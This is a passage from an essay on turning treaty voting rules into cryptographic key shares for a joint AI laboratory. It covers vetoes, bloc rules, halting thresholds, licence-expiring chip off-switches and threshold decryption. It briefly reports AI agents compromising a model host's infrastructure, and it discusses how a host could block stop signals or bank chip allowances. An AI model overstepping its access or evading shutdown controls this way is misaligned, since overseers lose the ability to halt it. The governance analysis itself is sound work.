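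A dealer can use "or" directly, so none of this adds many key shares. With one share per inhabitant, the 24 rules for 2014 would take almost 12 billion shares, because 22 of them repeat the population weights. The treaty's own formula uses those weights once and takes about 507 million shares, plus 56 for the two requirements on the number of states.

The more relevant measure for a dealer is the *Boolean dimension*, the smallest number of weighted rules, counting repeats, in a formula that may use both "and" and "or". Kurz and Napel proved that it is three for the 28-member Council. The treaty's formula uses three, and no two weighted rules joined by "and" or by "or" can express the same rule. A formula using only "or" would need at least 2,000 weighted rules, even more than one using only "and".

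A low Boolean dimension doesn't guarantee small shares, as the population weights show. Some rules have no short formula, and Kurz and Napel cite a proof that the Boolean dimension can grow exponentially with the number of voters. But a clause that negotiators can state in two sentences probably has a short formula, whatever its dimension.

### When the population figures change

Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2025), the Council revises its population figures every 1 January, using the data that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has available on 30 September of the year before. The total for votes in 2025 was 451,028,881, according to Agence Europe's *Updating of EU Member States’ population figures for calculating qualified majority voting* (2024). The total has since risen, and the threshold has risen by about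 737,000 people. A single state's figure can change by more than that. An earlier version of the same table from the Council of the European Union listed Germany at 84.3 million, or 18.72 percent, while the 2026 version lists it at 83.5 million, or 18.47 percent.

The next revision of the population figures may change who can block a decision. Portugal's statistics office has revised its estimates and now puts the country's population on 1 January 2026 at 11,424,031, according to ECO News' *Portugal becomes EU’s ninth most populous country*. Council votes currently use 10,749,635. If the higher figure replaced it and nothing else changed, Germany, France, Ireland and Luxembourg would fall about 234,000 people short of a blocking minority, and the other 23 states could pass proposals that these four can block today.

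If a dealer issued new population shares to match the revised figures, the old ones would still recover the same part of the key. The two sets of 27 shares could stay as they are, since they only count states. Sharing the same part twice encodes "or", so any coalition that met either year's population criterion could recover that part. Each revision would let more coalitions open the lock, and a state that gained a blocking minority could not rely on it. The members could promise to delete their old shares, but nobody can verify that a government has kept no copy.

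The members therefore need a new key. Somebody has to decrypt the model weights, encrypt them again under the new key and destroy every copy encrypted under the old one. Coalitions that qualified under the old figures can still decrypt any copy that survives. The changeover also needs an authorized coalition under the old shares, so states that would lose influence could hold it up if there were enough of them.

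A public file could at least let each government keep its secret share. Binu and Sreekumar describe a 1995 scheme by Christian Cachin in which every member keeps one short share and the remaining information goes on a public noticeboard. The dealer can add members by changing the noticeboard, without sending new shares to existing members. A similar method should work for a change of weights, with a new key and a new public file each year. But members of Cachin's scheme reveal their shares when they recover a secret, so they would need new ones after any year in which they used the key. The scheme also relies on functions that are hard to reverse, so it does not provide perfect secrecy.

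The Council adopted the 2026 figures on 17 November 2025, about six weeks before they took effect. That may be enough time to deal new shares to 27 governments, but re-encrypting the weights every year would expose them every year. A joint laboratory could fix its members' votes for several years at a time and change them only when it had to replace the key anyway, for example after training a new model.

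## Vetoes and the consent of blocs

A veto means that no decision can pass without a particular member's consent, however many votes the others have. A treaty can grant a veto in its text, or its voting weights can create one implicitly. Key shares can reproduce both kinds, but a veto that depends on the weights can disappear when the membership changes.

### Mandatory shares

The direct way to give a party a veto is to give it a *mandatory share*, without which no coalition is authorized. Simmons (1991), in *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, imagines a treaty between the United States and three allies. The United States wants a veto, and the allies want a guarantee that nothing happens unless at least two of them agree.

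If the secret is 7 and the dealer works modulo 17, the dealer can draw the random number 12 for the United States. Adding it to the secret gives 19, or 2 modulo 17. The dealer then shares the 2 among the three allies, using a line with a slope of 3, so they receive 5, 8 and 11. Any two allies can recover the 2 and subtract the American 12 to get −10, or 7 modulo 17. Without the 12, the three allies together can recover only the 2, which is compatible with every possible secret. The United States and a single ally cannot recover the secret either, because one point does not determine a line.

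In *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing*, Schillinger and Schindelhauer (2019) prove that a dealer can add any number of mandatory shares to Shamir's scheme in this way, while each party still keeps only one number the size of the key. The other parties can follow any rule among themselves. Simmons lists the twenty essentially different rules for four parties who each matter to some coalition. Five of these rules include a veto, and each of the five combines a mandatory share with a rule for the other three parties.

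### Vetoes that come from the weights

A member also has a veto if the others cannot reach the quota, which happens when its votes exceed the total minus the quota. For the charter's funding rule, that difference is 100 − 65 = 35 votes, so A, with 40 votes, has a veto and B, with 20, does not.

The same arithmetic gives the United States a veto at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Some major decisions need 70 percent of the votes and others 85 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The United States currently has about 16.5 percent, so the other members, with 83.5 percent, can reach 70 without it but not 85. The Congressional Research Service puts the American share at 17.43 percent, but this appears to be its share of the members' financial subscriptions. Every member also receives the same number of basic votes, which slightly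 lowers the largest contributors' share of the votes. A dealer who weighted key shares by subscriptions would preserve the American veto but overstate its margin, which is 1.5 percentage points.

Raising the quota is a clumsy way to create a veto, because it lets other groups block decisions too. To give B a veto over funding this way, the charter's drafters would need to set the quota at 81, since the other members have 80 votes between them. Only 7 of the 21 coalitions that can now fund a training run could still do so, and C and F together could block funding, as could D and E. If the drafters instead left the quota at 65 and gave B a mandatory share, 15 of the 21 coalitions could still fund a run, and A and B would need only one other member to do so.

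At the IMF, any group with more than 15 percent of the votes can block a decision that needs 85 percent. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites 2002 research by Leech, which found that this requirement severely limits the IMF's ability to make decisions. Leech also found that the United States' score on a power index falls steeply as the quota rises.

The charter doesn't explicitly give A a veto, so it doesn't protect that veto if the membership changes. If a seventh member joined with 15 votes and the quota stayed at 65 percent, a decision would need 75 of 115 votes. The six members other than A would have exactly 75 and could fund training runs without it. If the members want A to have a veto, the charter should say so and the dealer should give A a mandatory share. If they don't, they need to notice the veto before the dealer issues shares, because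 the shares will enforce it even if nobody intended it.

### The Security Council with 45 shares or 15

The Security Council weights worked out earlier, which ignore abstentions, give each permanent member 7 votes and each elected member 1, with a quota of 39. The five permanent members and any four elected members have 35 + 4 = 39 votes and can pass a resolution. Without one permanent member, the other four and all ten elected members have 28 + 10 = 38 votes and cannot pass it.

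With virtual shares, the dealer would make 45 shares, any 39 of which recover the key. As with A's 40 funding shares, stealing part of a permanent member's holding would defeat its veto. The other fourteen members would need only one of its seven shares. Enlarging the Council could have the same effect. If an eleventh elected member received one share and the quota stayed at 39, four permanent members and the eleven elected members would hold 28 + 11 = 39 shares, enough to recover the key without the fifth permanent member.

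Mandatory shares avoid both problems. The dealer splits the key into six random parts, gives one to each of the five permanent members, and shares the sixth among the ten elected members so that any four can recover it. This takes fifteen shares, one per member. A thief would have to steal a permanent member's entire share to defeat its veto, and an eleventh elected member could receive a share of the sixth part without affecting any veto.

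### The transfer rule in four parts

The charter allows a transfer of weights only with the consent of A, B, either C or D, and either E or F. To encode this, the dealer splits the transfer key into four random parts that add up to it. In this example, the key is again 7 and the arithmetic is modulo 17.

| Part of the key | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| 4 | A |
| 9 | B |
| 3 | C and D |
| 8 | E and F |

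The parts add up to 24, or 7 modulo 17. A, B, C and E together hold all four parts and can recover the key. A, B, C and D hold only three different parts, because C and D hold the same one. Without the part that E and F hold, they cannot rule out any key.

Each member keeps one number, the minimum for any scheme, even though no single set of weights can express this rule. The funding rule is weighted, but no scheme for it lets every member keep just one share the size of the key. Knowing whether a rule is weighted is therefore little help in predicting how many shares it needs.

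The members can also set up this key without a dealer. A and B each choose a random number, C and D agree on one, and E and F agree on another. A mechanism then adds the numbers to form the key, as in the protocol of Ingemarsson and Simmons. If another state later joins E and F's bloc, it needs only a copy of their number, and the existing shares stay the same.

### Minimum consents from each bloc

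The transfer rule is a *compartmented rule*, which requires a set number of consents from each of several blocs. Simmons (1990) introduced such rules in *How to (Really) Share a Secret* with the example of a treaty under which two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American one must agree.

*Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation* (Tassa and Dyn, 2009) describes a more general version that Ernest Brickell studied. This version sets a minimum for each bloc and an overall minimum, which may be higher than the bloc minimums combined. Forethought's plan, for example, could require six of the nine founders, including at least one each from North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Of the 84 possible groups of six, seven include neither the United States nor Canada, and one includes none of the three European founders. The regional requirement would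 exclude only these eight groups.

A dealer can encode this by splitting the key into three parts. Any six of nine Shamir shares recover the first part. The United States and Canada each receive a copy of the second, and the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Germany each receive a copy of the third. The Asia-Pacific founders need no part of their own, because the other two regions have only five founders between them. The scheme uses 14 numbers, and no founder keeps more than two. Brickell proved that one number per member is always enough for rules of this type, but his method requires the dealer to check many matrices, and a laboratory with nine members would gain little from saving five numbers.

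Tassa and Dyn also consider the opposite kind of rule, which caps how many consents from one bloc can count. More members of the bloc may still consent, but their consents have no effect. The rule is therefore monotone, which it would not be if too many consents from one bloc invalidated the decision.

Suppose a decision needs four consents from three blocs, with at most two counting from each. In Tassa and Dyn's scheme, the dealer draws a random line for each bloc and gives each member one point on its bloc's line. Two members of a bloc determine their line, so a third adds nothing. The secret is the sum of the three lines' heights at an agreed position. The three lines have six unknown numbers, which would normally take six members to find, so the dealer publishes two equations linking the lines to reduce the number needed to four. The dealer can choose the points' positions at random.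 If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime as large as those used for real keys, the chance of picking positions that make the scheme fail is negligible.

Caps and minimums can always express the same rules with two blocs, but not necessarily with three. In the example, two members from each of two blocs can act without the third bloc. A rule requiring four consents, including at least one from every bloc, would prevent this. Drafters who want to guarantee every bloc a say should therefore set minimums instead of caps.

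A cap of one consent per bloc is easy to encode, because the dealer can give all members of the bloc the same share. Schillinger and Schindelhauer call these "redundant" shares. In their example, a vault opens with the codes of the owner, the head of security and two others chosen from three managers and three shift leaders, with at most one shift leader among them. Listing every permitted group takes 48 shares, while giving the shift leaders copies of one share reduces this to eight, one per person. A joint laboratory could give the states in a close alliance the same share if the other members wanted the alliance to count as only one consent.

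### Colonels and majors

In a *hierarchical rule*, a higher-ranked member can stand in for a lower-ranked one. Simmons gives the example of a missile that any two colonels or any three majors can launch. One colonel and two majors must also be able to launch it, since a colonel can do anything a major can. Two separate Shamir schemes, one for each rank, would not allow this, because the mixed group is one colonel short in the first scheme and one major short in the second.

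Virtual shares would solve this. If each colonel has three shares, each major has two and the quota is six, then two colonels, three majors, or one colonel and two majors can launch the missile, while one colonel and one major cannot. Simmons objected that the most senior people would have the most secret data to guard. That hardly matters with three shares. Some rules with ranks, however, cannot be encoded by any allocation of shares.

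Simmons's alternative gives every officer a single point. The dealer chooses a secret plane and a secret line within it. A public line crosses the plane at a point on the secret line, and that point is the secret. Colonels receive points on the secret line, and majors receive points elsewhere in the plane. Two colonels can reconstruct the secret line and find where it meets the public one. Three majors, or one colonel and two majors, can reconstruct the plane and find the same point. The line through one colonel's point and one major's point misses the public line. The dealer must place the points so that no two majors' points line up with a colonel's or with the secret.

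Under this rule, the senior rank has no veto, because enough majors can act without any colonel. Tassa (2007), in *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing*, considers organisations that require some senior consent. A bank may require three employees to sign a transfer, including at least one department manager. A joint laboratory might similarly require three members, including at least one founder.

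Tassa's scheme gives founders points on a curve and gives other members only its slope at given points. Suppose the laboratory has two founders, numbered 1 and 2, and three associates, numbered 3, 4 and 5. The dealer chooses the curve f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x², where 7 is the secret, and calculates all shares modulo 17. The founders receive the curve's heights at x = 1 and 2, which are 12 and 4. The associates receive its slopes at x = 3, 4 and 5, which are 15, 2 and 6, calculated from the derivative 3 + 4x.

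Associates 3 and 4 can work out that the derivative is 3 + 4x, so the curve is 3x + 2x² plus an unknown constant, which is the secret. At x = 1, the known terms add up to 5. Founder 1 contributes the curve's height there, 12, and the group subtracts 5 to get the secret, 7. The three associates cannot find the secret by themselves, because taking the derivative removes the constant.

The members' numbers must be chosen carefully. If an associate had the number 9, its share would be 3 + 36 = 39, or 5 modulo 17. Founder 1 could subtract this from its own 12 and learn the secret without a third member. An associate with the number 10 would receive 9, which the two founders can already calculate by subtracting 12 from 4, so the three could not recover the secret even though the rule authorizes them. Tassa proves that, with a large prime, choosing the numbers at random makes such failures extremely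 unlikely. Numbering the members in order of rank rules them out if the prime is large enough.

The scheme extends to more ranks. In one of Tassa's examples, a decision needs seven members, including at least four from the top two ranks and at least two from the top rank. Top-rank members receive values of the curve, second-rank members receive values of its second derivative, and third-rank members receive values of its fourth.

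To require approval from at least three members, including at least one founder, a laboratory could instead split the key into two parts. It would share the first part among all members with a threshold of three and give each founder a copy of the second. Each founder would then keep two numbers instead of one, but the dealer would not need to number the members carefully. This is probably better for a treaty because officials can check it more easily.

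### An ambiguous clause

A treaty clause that requires "the consent of a founding member and two other members" could describe either a hierarchical or a compartmented rule, because it is unclear whether a second founder can be one of the "other members". The table compares both readings with the rule for colonels and majors, using a laboratory with two founders and three associates as the example.

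| Rule | Two founders | Two founders, one associate | One founder, two associates | Three associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two founders, or any three members | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Three members, at least one a founder | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| One founder and two associates | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The rule for colonels and majors suits clauses about deputies and succession. For example, a government might let either two ministers or three senior officials use its share, so that the share remains usable after an attack on its leadership. Tassa's rule suits clauses that guarantee founders a role but let them fill any of the places. The compartmented rule suits clauses that protect each bloc from the others, such as the requirement for a majority in each of several chambers of the International Seabed Authority's Council.

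The Security Council's clause does not have this ambiguity, although it counts permanent members toward the nine required votes. All five permanent members must agree, so the other four votes must come from elected members.

### Lost and withheld shares

The main drawback of a mandatory share is that losing it blocks everyone. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to void its 2025 election for this reason. Three trustees each held part of the key material, and all three had to take part to decrypt the result. According to the IACR's statement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one trustee irretrievably lost his private key, so nobody could obtain the result.

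The IACR had required all three trustees so that no two could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the IACR evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. The IACR immediately started a new election. The trustee, Moti Yung, resigned, and the IACR plans to let any two of three trustees decrypt in future, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). If each trustee independently had a 2 percent chance of losing a key, decryption would fail 5.9 percent of the time with all three required and about 0.1 percent of the time with two required.

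A treaty that grants vetoes cannot adopt this remedy without abolishing them. A laboratory also cannot simply repeat a training run as the IACR repeated its election. If A lost its part of the transfer key and no other key opened the same file, the encrypted weights would be unusable.

Schillinger and Schindelhauer acknowledge that mandatory shares bring back the risk of loss that secret sharing was meant to reduce. They suggest dividing each mandatory share among several people. A could split its number among three of its own sites so that any two can recover it. A thief who robbed a single site would gain nothing, unlike one who stole some of A's virtual shares.

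This does not help if A refuses to use its share. The treaty gives A the right to refuse, but the others cannot tell a refusal from a loss, so A could claim to have lost its share to avoid the political consequences of a veto. The members could leave a backup copy of A's share with an agent, but the agent could then override A's veto.

A could also pretend to agree and enter a false number. The members would recover the wrong key without knowing whose number was false. Simmons notes that detecting or correcting false shares generally takes more shares than recovering the secret, and the transfer rule has no extra parts to compare. The members could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each part when they create the key. Anyone could then check a number against its fingerprint, but could not feasibly work out the number from the fingerprint.

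### Delegating a veto in private

A veto holder can also give its power away. In the transfer example, A could split its 4 into 9 for C and 12 for E, which add up to 21, or 4 modulo 17. B, C and E could then transfer the weights without A. D and F could not detect this, because their shares and A's would work exactly as before.

The protocol of Ingemarsson and Simmons uses this kind of delegation deliberately. It could also let a state's allies act for it if an attack destroyed its government. No state can give away another's veto in this way, so B's consent would still be needed.

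But the other members may have agreed to the charter because they expected A to judge each transfer for itself. F, for example, accepted a rule under which E's consent can replace its own, perhaps because A would always have to agree as well. A's next government might also want the veto back. Restoring it would require a new key, as updating population shares does, and B, C and E could still open any surviving copy encrypted under the old key.

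The laboratory could keep each share inside a tamper-resistant device that never reveals it. This would stop A from copying its share, but A could still lend the device to an ally or promise to use it whenever the ally asked.

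## A lower threshold for halting than for deploying

Members without a veto can still block a decision if enough of them refuse. Under the six-member charter, any two members can order a halt, but blocking a deployment usually takes more. The drafters might want this because an unnecessary halt mostly causes delay, while a dangerous deployment can do lasting harm. Key shares let members refuse a decision, but they cannot carry out a halt.

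### Who can block a deployment

A *blocking coalition* is a set of members whose refusal leaves the others without an authorized coalition. The *dual access structure* is the list of all blocking coalitions of a given access structure. *Secret sharing and duality* (Csirmaz, 2019) defines a coalition as being in the dual exactly when the members outside it are together unauthorized.

Deployment requires A and any three of the other five members, B, C, D, E and F. A coalition can therefore block deployment if it contains A or any three of the others, because the members outside it would then lack A or have too few of the others. Of the 64 possible coalitions, 16 can deploy and 48 can block.

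When the rule is a formula, the shortcut is to swap "and" with "or" throughout and replace each requirement for t of n members with one for n − t + 1. "A and three of the other five" becomes "A or three of the other five", and the transfer rule becomes "A, or B, or both C and D, or both E and F". Applying the shortcut twice gives back the original rule. For a weighted rule, the earlier arithmetic for one member's veto also works for a coalition. B and C together have 35 votes, one too few to block funding for a training run.

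E and F cannot stop a deployment by refusing, because A, B, C and D hold all the shares they need. But the charter lets E and F order a halt.

### Why a key cannot enforce a halt

Suppose A, B, C and D have recovered the deployment key, and the laboratory's machines have decrypted the weights and are running the model. If E and F now withhold their shares, the model keeps running, as it would even if all six members withheld theirs.

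If nobody kept the key from an earlier decryption, withholding a share can prevent the next one, for example when the laboratory wants to load the model onto new machines. It cannot erase copies that are already decrypted.

The dealer can split a separate halting key so that any two members can recover it, which matches the charter's rule exactly. But the key is only a number, so it halts nothing unless some machine responds to it. Simmons had such machines in mind when he listed uses for shared control, including self-destruct commands for stray missiles and signals that turn minefields on and off.

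A joint laboratory could build its machines to stop when they receive an order, or to stop unless they receive fresh consent.

### A signed stop order

In the first approach, any two members jointly produce a threshold signature, which is a single signature made without assembling the signing key. The machines check it and shut down. Only a signed order has any effect, so an absent member does not count as an objector. Objections can count here because a machine responds to them.

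However, a stop order works only if it reaches the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for AI chips with built-in controls, points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block any stop signal. In a joint laboratory, a state that had seized the data centres on its territory could cut the cable, and the order would then fail when the members most need it.

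The members also need to know whether the order worked. With Simmons's minefield, a nation must be sure that the mines are off before it sends a convoy through, but a mine that reports its status may give away its position. For his missile battery, he suggested that entering a recall should produce a number that could not be obtained any other way, which the battery would send back as proof. AI chips could return a similar confirmation, but if none came, the members would not know whether the order had failed or somebody had blocked the reply.

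A low halting threshold is useless if each member waits for another to send the order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how, in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though anyone there had the authority to press it.

### Renewal as the dual of a halt

The second approach is a dead man's switch, which stops a machine unless somebody keeps it going. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each AI chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs. Each circuit starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it to an authorizer, who returns a signed licence for that number. The circuit checks the signature and raises its allowance, which falls by one with each operation.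 When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops. The owner cannot reuse an old licence because it doesn't match the new random number. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would occupy less than 1 percent of an Nvidia H100 chip.

Cutting the cable no longer helps a state that wants to keep the machines running, because the licences have to get through.

If any two of the six members may halt, renewal must fail with four signatures and succeed with five. The rule "five of six must renew" is the dual of "any two may halt". The members can share the licence-signing key under this dual rule, and any two can then force a halt by not signing. Csirmaz notes that the dual of a linear scheme has the same maximum share size as the original, so this approach does not require larger shares. Whether the most efficient schemes for a rule and its dual always have equal share sizes is an open question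 in general, but it does not matter for rules as simple as the charter's.

Two members who forget to sign have the same effect as two who object. If each member independently misses 5 percent of renewals, all six sign 73.5 percent of the time, and exactly one misses 23.2 percent of the time. In the other 3.3 percent of renewals, at least two members miss and the renewal fails by accident. With weekly renewals, the chance of a year without such a failure is 0.9672⁵², or 18 percent, so the chance of at least one accidental halt is about 82 percent.

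| Members who must renew | Members who can halt | Renewals that fail by accident | Chance of an accidental halt in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Any one | 26.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Any five | Any two | 3.3% | 82% |
| Any four | Any three | 0.2% | 11% |
| Any one | All six together | Almost none | Almost none |

If each member missed 1 percent of renewals, the five-of-six rule would cause an accidental halt in only about 7 percent of years. The members could also make each licence last two weeks but still renew it weekly, so that the machines stopped only after two failures in a row. With the original miss rate of 5 percent, this would reduce the yearly risk of an accidental halt to about 5 percent if each week's misses were independent of the last. In practice they often wouldn't be, since a government in crisis or under cyberattack may be out of reach for weeks.

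Longer licences also delay deliberate halts. With weekly licences, two members who object just after a renewal must wait almost a week for the machines to stop. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that the parties have time to restore lost communications. A joint laboratory should probably use both signed halt orders and expiring licences. A signed order would stop the machines within seconds if the host cooperated, and the licences would run out within a week or so if it did not.

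Petrie's allowance is measured in operations, not days, so a host might be able to leave some chips idle and use their saved allowance after the others had stopped signing. The design in Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) avoids this with a clock on the chip, but the clock then needs protection too. Petrie also recommends keeping several copies of the authorization keys, because losing them all would disable the chips permanently. But anyone who could use a backup of E's share could renew in E's name during a halt, so each member would have to guard its own copies.

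Either approach stops only the machines it covers, so it would not stop a copy of the weights running on ordinary chips. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a shutdown may also come too late, since other people and systems may already have acted on what the model produced. Members must also know which system to stop. Perez describes how, in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

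### Who signs the licences

Much of the engineering work on licensed chips leaves this question open. Petrie calls it out of scope, though he mentions national regulators and the parties to an international agreement as candidates. He recommends that several independent parties jointly hold the signing key, but his reason is to protect it from theft. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) refers only to a "license provider" working under national regulation or company policy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* relies on a trusted authority to control renewals, but the members of a joint laboratory may be unable to agree on one.

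*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how a licence could need a signature from any one of a set of governments, from a majority or from all of them. Requiring all of them lets any one government shut the chips down, though it may seem the strongest safeguard against misuse of the system. Aarne and Petrie suggest a licence that any one major state can sign, so that nobody's chips can be disabled unless all of those states refuse. This protects users from political shutdowns, but it would make the charter's two-member halt impossible.

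Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar problem with the rules built into their chips. The rules expire after a set time, perhaps three months, and the chips then lock unless the approving states renew the rules. If every approver had to sign an extension, any of them could demand concessions in return for its signature. This would be most dangerous if an approver had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. But if one signature were enough, an approver could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority is a compromise, although with three approvers, any two could still pressure the third.

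They also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI development should perhaps continue only with the consent of every major stakeholder. The veto would be easier to accept if it applied to research chips but not to chips that run deployed services. The charter's low halting threshold rests on similar reasoning, and a five-of-six renewal rule would be easier to accept if a missed signature did not also shut down services people depend on.

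Another way to reduce that disruption is to let chips without a current licence do a limited range of work. They might run in small clusters, or run models that the authorities have approved as safe. But a model's dangers may emerge long after its release, and because the approvals would be irrevocable, the members could not halt an approved model by withholding licences.

None of this helps a laboratory that needs to halt a model soon. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews twenty proposed mechanisms and finds that enforcement built into hardware is among those that treaties need most, but also among the least mature. He cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. In a survey of past incidents, Perez had two language models classify 1,213 cases of harm from AI. By their classification, nobody had stopped the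 system in roughly 80 percent of the cases. For systems that act with some autonomy, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop them, while for informational and economic harms they mostly lacked the legal authority. The models may have misclassified some cases, but the pattern suggests that a well-drafted halting clause will not be enough without machines that can carry it out.

### When some members deploy and others halt

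Under the charter, A, B, C and D can order a model's deployment while E and F order a halt. Both orders are valid, and the charter does not specify which one the machines should follow.

Such conflicts cannot arise if no member signs both orders and every coalition that can halt shares at least one member with every coalition that can deploy. The overlap requirement is the same as requiring every halting coalition to be able to block deployment, because a deploying coalition that shares no member with a halting coalition can act without it. Of the charter's 15 pairs, only the five that include A meet this requirement. The other ten fail because A and the remaining three members can always deploy.

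When every member counts equally, the condition holds if the two thresholds add up to more than the number of members. With six members, needing four to deploy and three to halt satisfies it, but needing four to deploy and two to halt does not.

The charter could avoid conflicts by letting only A or any three of the others halt a deployment. But these are exactly the coalitions that can already block deployment, so E and F would lose the extra power the low threshold was meant to give them. Whenever a treaty lets a coalition halt a deployment it could not have blocked, the remaining members can deploy against its wishes, so the drafters have to decide what happens in a conflict.

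Sharing a member does not guarantee consistency, because that member could sign both orders. For a similar problem with their rule updates, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each state keep its signing key in a device that numbers or time-stamps everything it signs. The laboratory's machines could use the numbers or time stamps to detect contradictory orders, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

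The treaty has to specify which order prevails. If a deployment order overrides a halt, A, B, C and D can ignore a halt by E and F, and the low threshold achieves little. If a halt overrides deployment and has no time limit, any two members have a permanent veto, so deployment in effect needs five members to support or tolerate it.

The treaty must also say who may restart the system. Under a renewal rule, the machines need five signatures to start again, so the two members who stopped them can keep them off, whether or not the drafters considered this. A stop order alone doesn't determine who may restart them. Perez found the same gap in existing law. Of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed, only seven have binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully specifies when it may resume.

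A treaty could make restarting depend on fixing the problem that caused the halt, as happened in at least one recent case. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, the company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew two models from everyone. It restored access in stages after training a classifier to block the safeguard bypass the government had cited. Key shares provide no way to check whether a fix works, so the treaty would have to name a body or a coalition to decide.

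Finally, the treaty should say whether a halt expires. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), most proposals to limit AI development envisage an eventual end, because broad restrictions give up the benefits of AI. A joint laboratory could let any two members halt a model for 30 days, after which A and any three others could restart it. The halt would last longer only if A or three of the others refused to restart the model. E and F would have a month to present their evidence, but not a permanent veto. Similarly, in some blockchain systems a small group can pause activity but a larger one decides whether to resume it.

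The treaty would also need to stop E and F from ordering another halt on day 31, perhaps by allowing each pair only one halt for each version of a model. Key shares cannot enforce either limit, just as they could not have enforced Intelsat's 60-day wait, so the chips would need a clock and a record of past halts. They could accept licences with five signatures at any time, but licences signed by A and three others only after a halt had lasted 30 days.

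Because halts can be accidental, the treaty would benefit from a clause on how machines should stop. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to stop "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such provisions rarely specify what that means. For a training run, the treaty could require the machines to save an encrypted copy of their progress before they stop. If someone missed a signature, the laboratory would then lose some time, but not the whole run.

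### Kill switches for nine founders

Forethought's plan does not specify how many of the nine founders must agree to use its kill switches or who may restart the machines, and its draft treaty does not mention the switches. Since the leadership of every founder would have access to the switches, any one founder could presumably use them. New Zealand could then shut down a model that the other eight founders had agreed to deploy.

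If the switches work by sending a signal, the United States, which they are meant to restrain, could block the signal at its own data centres. If they work by withholding licence renewals, all nine founders must sign every renewal. If each founder independently missed 5 percent of renewals, 37 percent of renewals would fail by accident, and with weekly renewals the project would shut down about every third week.

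A better rule would require six of the nine founders to renew, the same threshold that the plan sets for decrypting the weights. Any four founders could then halt the machines, and the United States could not keep them running unless five others agreed. The same four could also prevent decryption, so halting and decrypting would not conflict. Accidental halts would occur in only about 3 percent of years. However, a founder with a well-founded worry would have to persuade three others to halt the machines.

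MacAskill's milder variant, in which each founder can destroy only its own chips, also avoids conflicts, since no founder can stop another's machines. But it does not stop the model either. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, 52 percent for the United States and 15 percent for the others combined, 78 percent of the chips would remain after the others had destroyed theirs. The United States might also be able to block the command to destroy any of the others' chips that were in American data centres.

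Destroying chips is also a poor response to an uncertain danger. A halt is most useful while the evidence is still unclear, but a founder would hesitate to destroy expensive hardware over a suspicion. The founder could instead issue short licences for its own chips and stop renewing them when it became worried. The other founders' chips would keep running, but the founder could switch its own back on if the worry proved unfounded.

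## Rebuilding the key, decrypting jointly or signing jointly

The access structure determines which members must cooperate, but not what they can do afterwards. Under the charter, A, B and C can fund a training run. If they rebuild a key from their shares to do this, anyone who sees that key can pay for the next run without a vote. If they jointly sign a payment order instead, they produce only that signed order, and the next payment needs a new joint signature.

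Members can also use their shares to decrypt one file without rebuilding the key. Or, instead of using shares, they can send signed ballots to a program that counts them.

### A rebuilt key keeps working

A rebuilt key works for as long as the system it unlocks accepts it. If a computer at the laboratory's bank combines the members' shares of the funding key, the computer's administrator or an intruder can copy the rebuilt key, and the 65-vote rule then no longer protects the account. The members could create a new key for every decision. They could also allow the key to be rebuilt only on a device that erases it afterwards, but they would then have to trust the device.

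The advantage of rebuilding is that Shamir's scheme does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard. The key can belong to an ordinary cipher that experts expect to withstand quantum computers, whereas the best-established methods of joint decryption and signing would not. Rebuilding therefore suits data that members expect to decrypt once, such as an emergency backup.

### Decrypting one file

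In *threshold decryption*, an authorized coalition decrypts one ciphertext without anyone assembling the decryption key. The lecture notes *Secret sharing* explain how to do this with ElGamal encryption, which relies on powers of a fixed number.

In this example the fixed number is 8, and the members keep only the remainders of its powers after division by 103. The 17th power of 8 leaves a remainder of 1, so the powers repeat every 17 steps and the exponents use arithmetic modulo 17, as in the earlier examples. Anyone can find an exponent by trial and error when the numbers are this small, but nobody knows a feasible way to do it on an ordinary computer with the much larger numbers in real systems. Members can therefore publish a power of the fixed number without revealing the exponent.

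The transfer key in the earlier example was 7, which the dealer split into 4 for A, 9 for B, 3 for C and D, and 8 for E and F. The matching public key is 8⁷, or 72. Suppose the laboratory has encrypted a model's weights with an ordinary cipher, using the file key 34. To encrypt the file key, it picks a random number, say 4, and calculates 8⁴ = 79 and 72⁴ = 23. It multiplies 34 by 23 to get 61, publishes 79 and 61, and deletes the 4 and the 34.

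If A, B, C and E agree to a transfer, each raises the published 79 to the power of its own share.

| Member | Share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 79⁴ = 13 |
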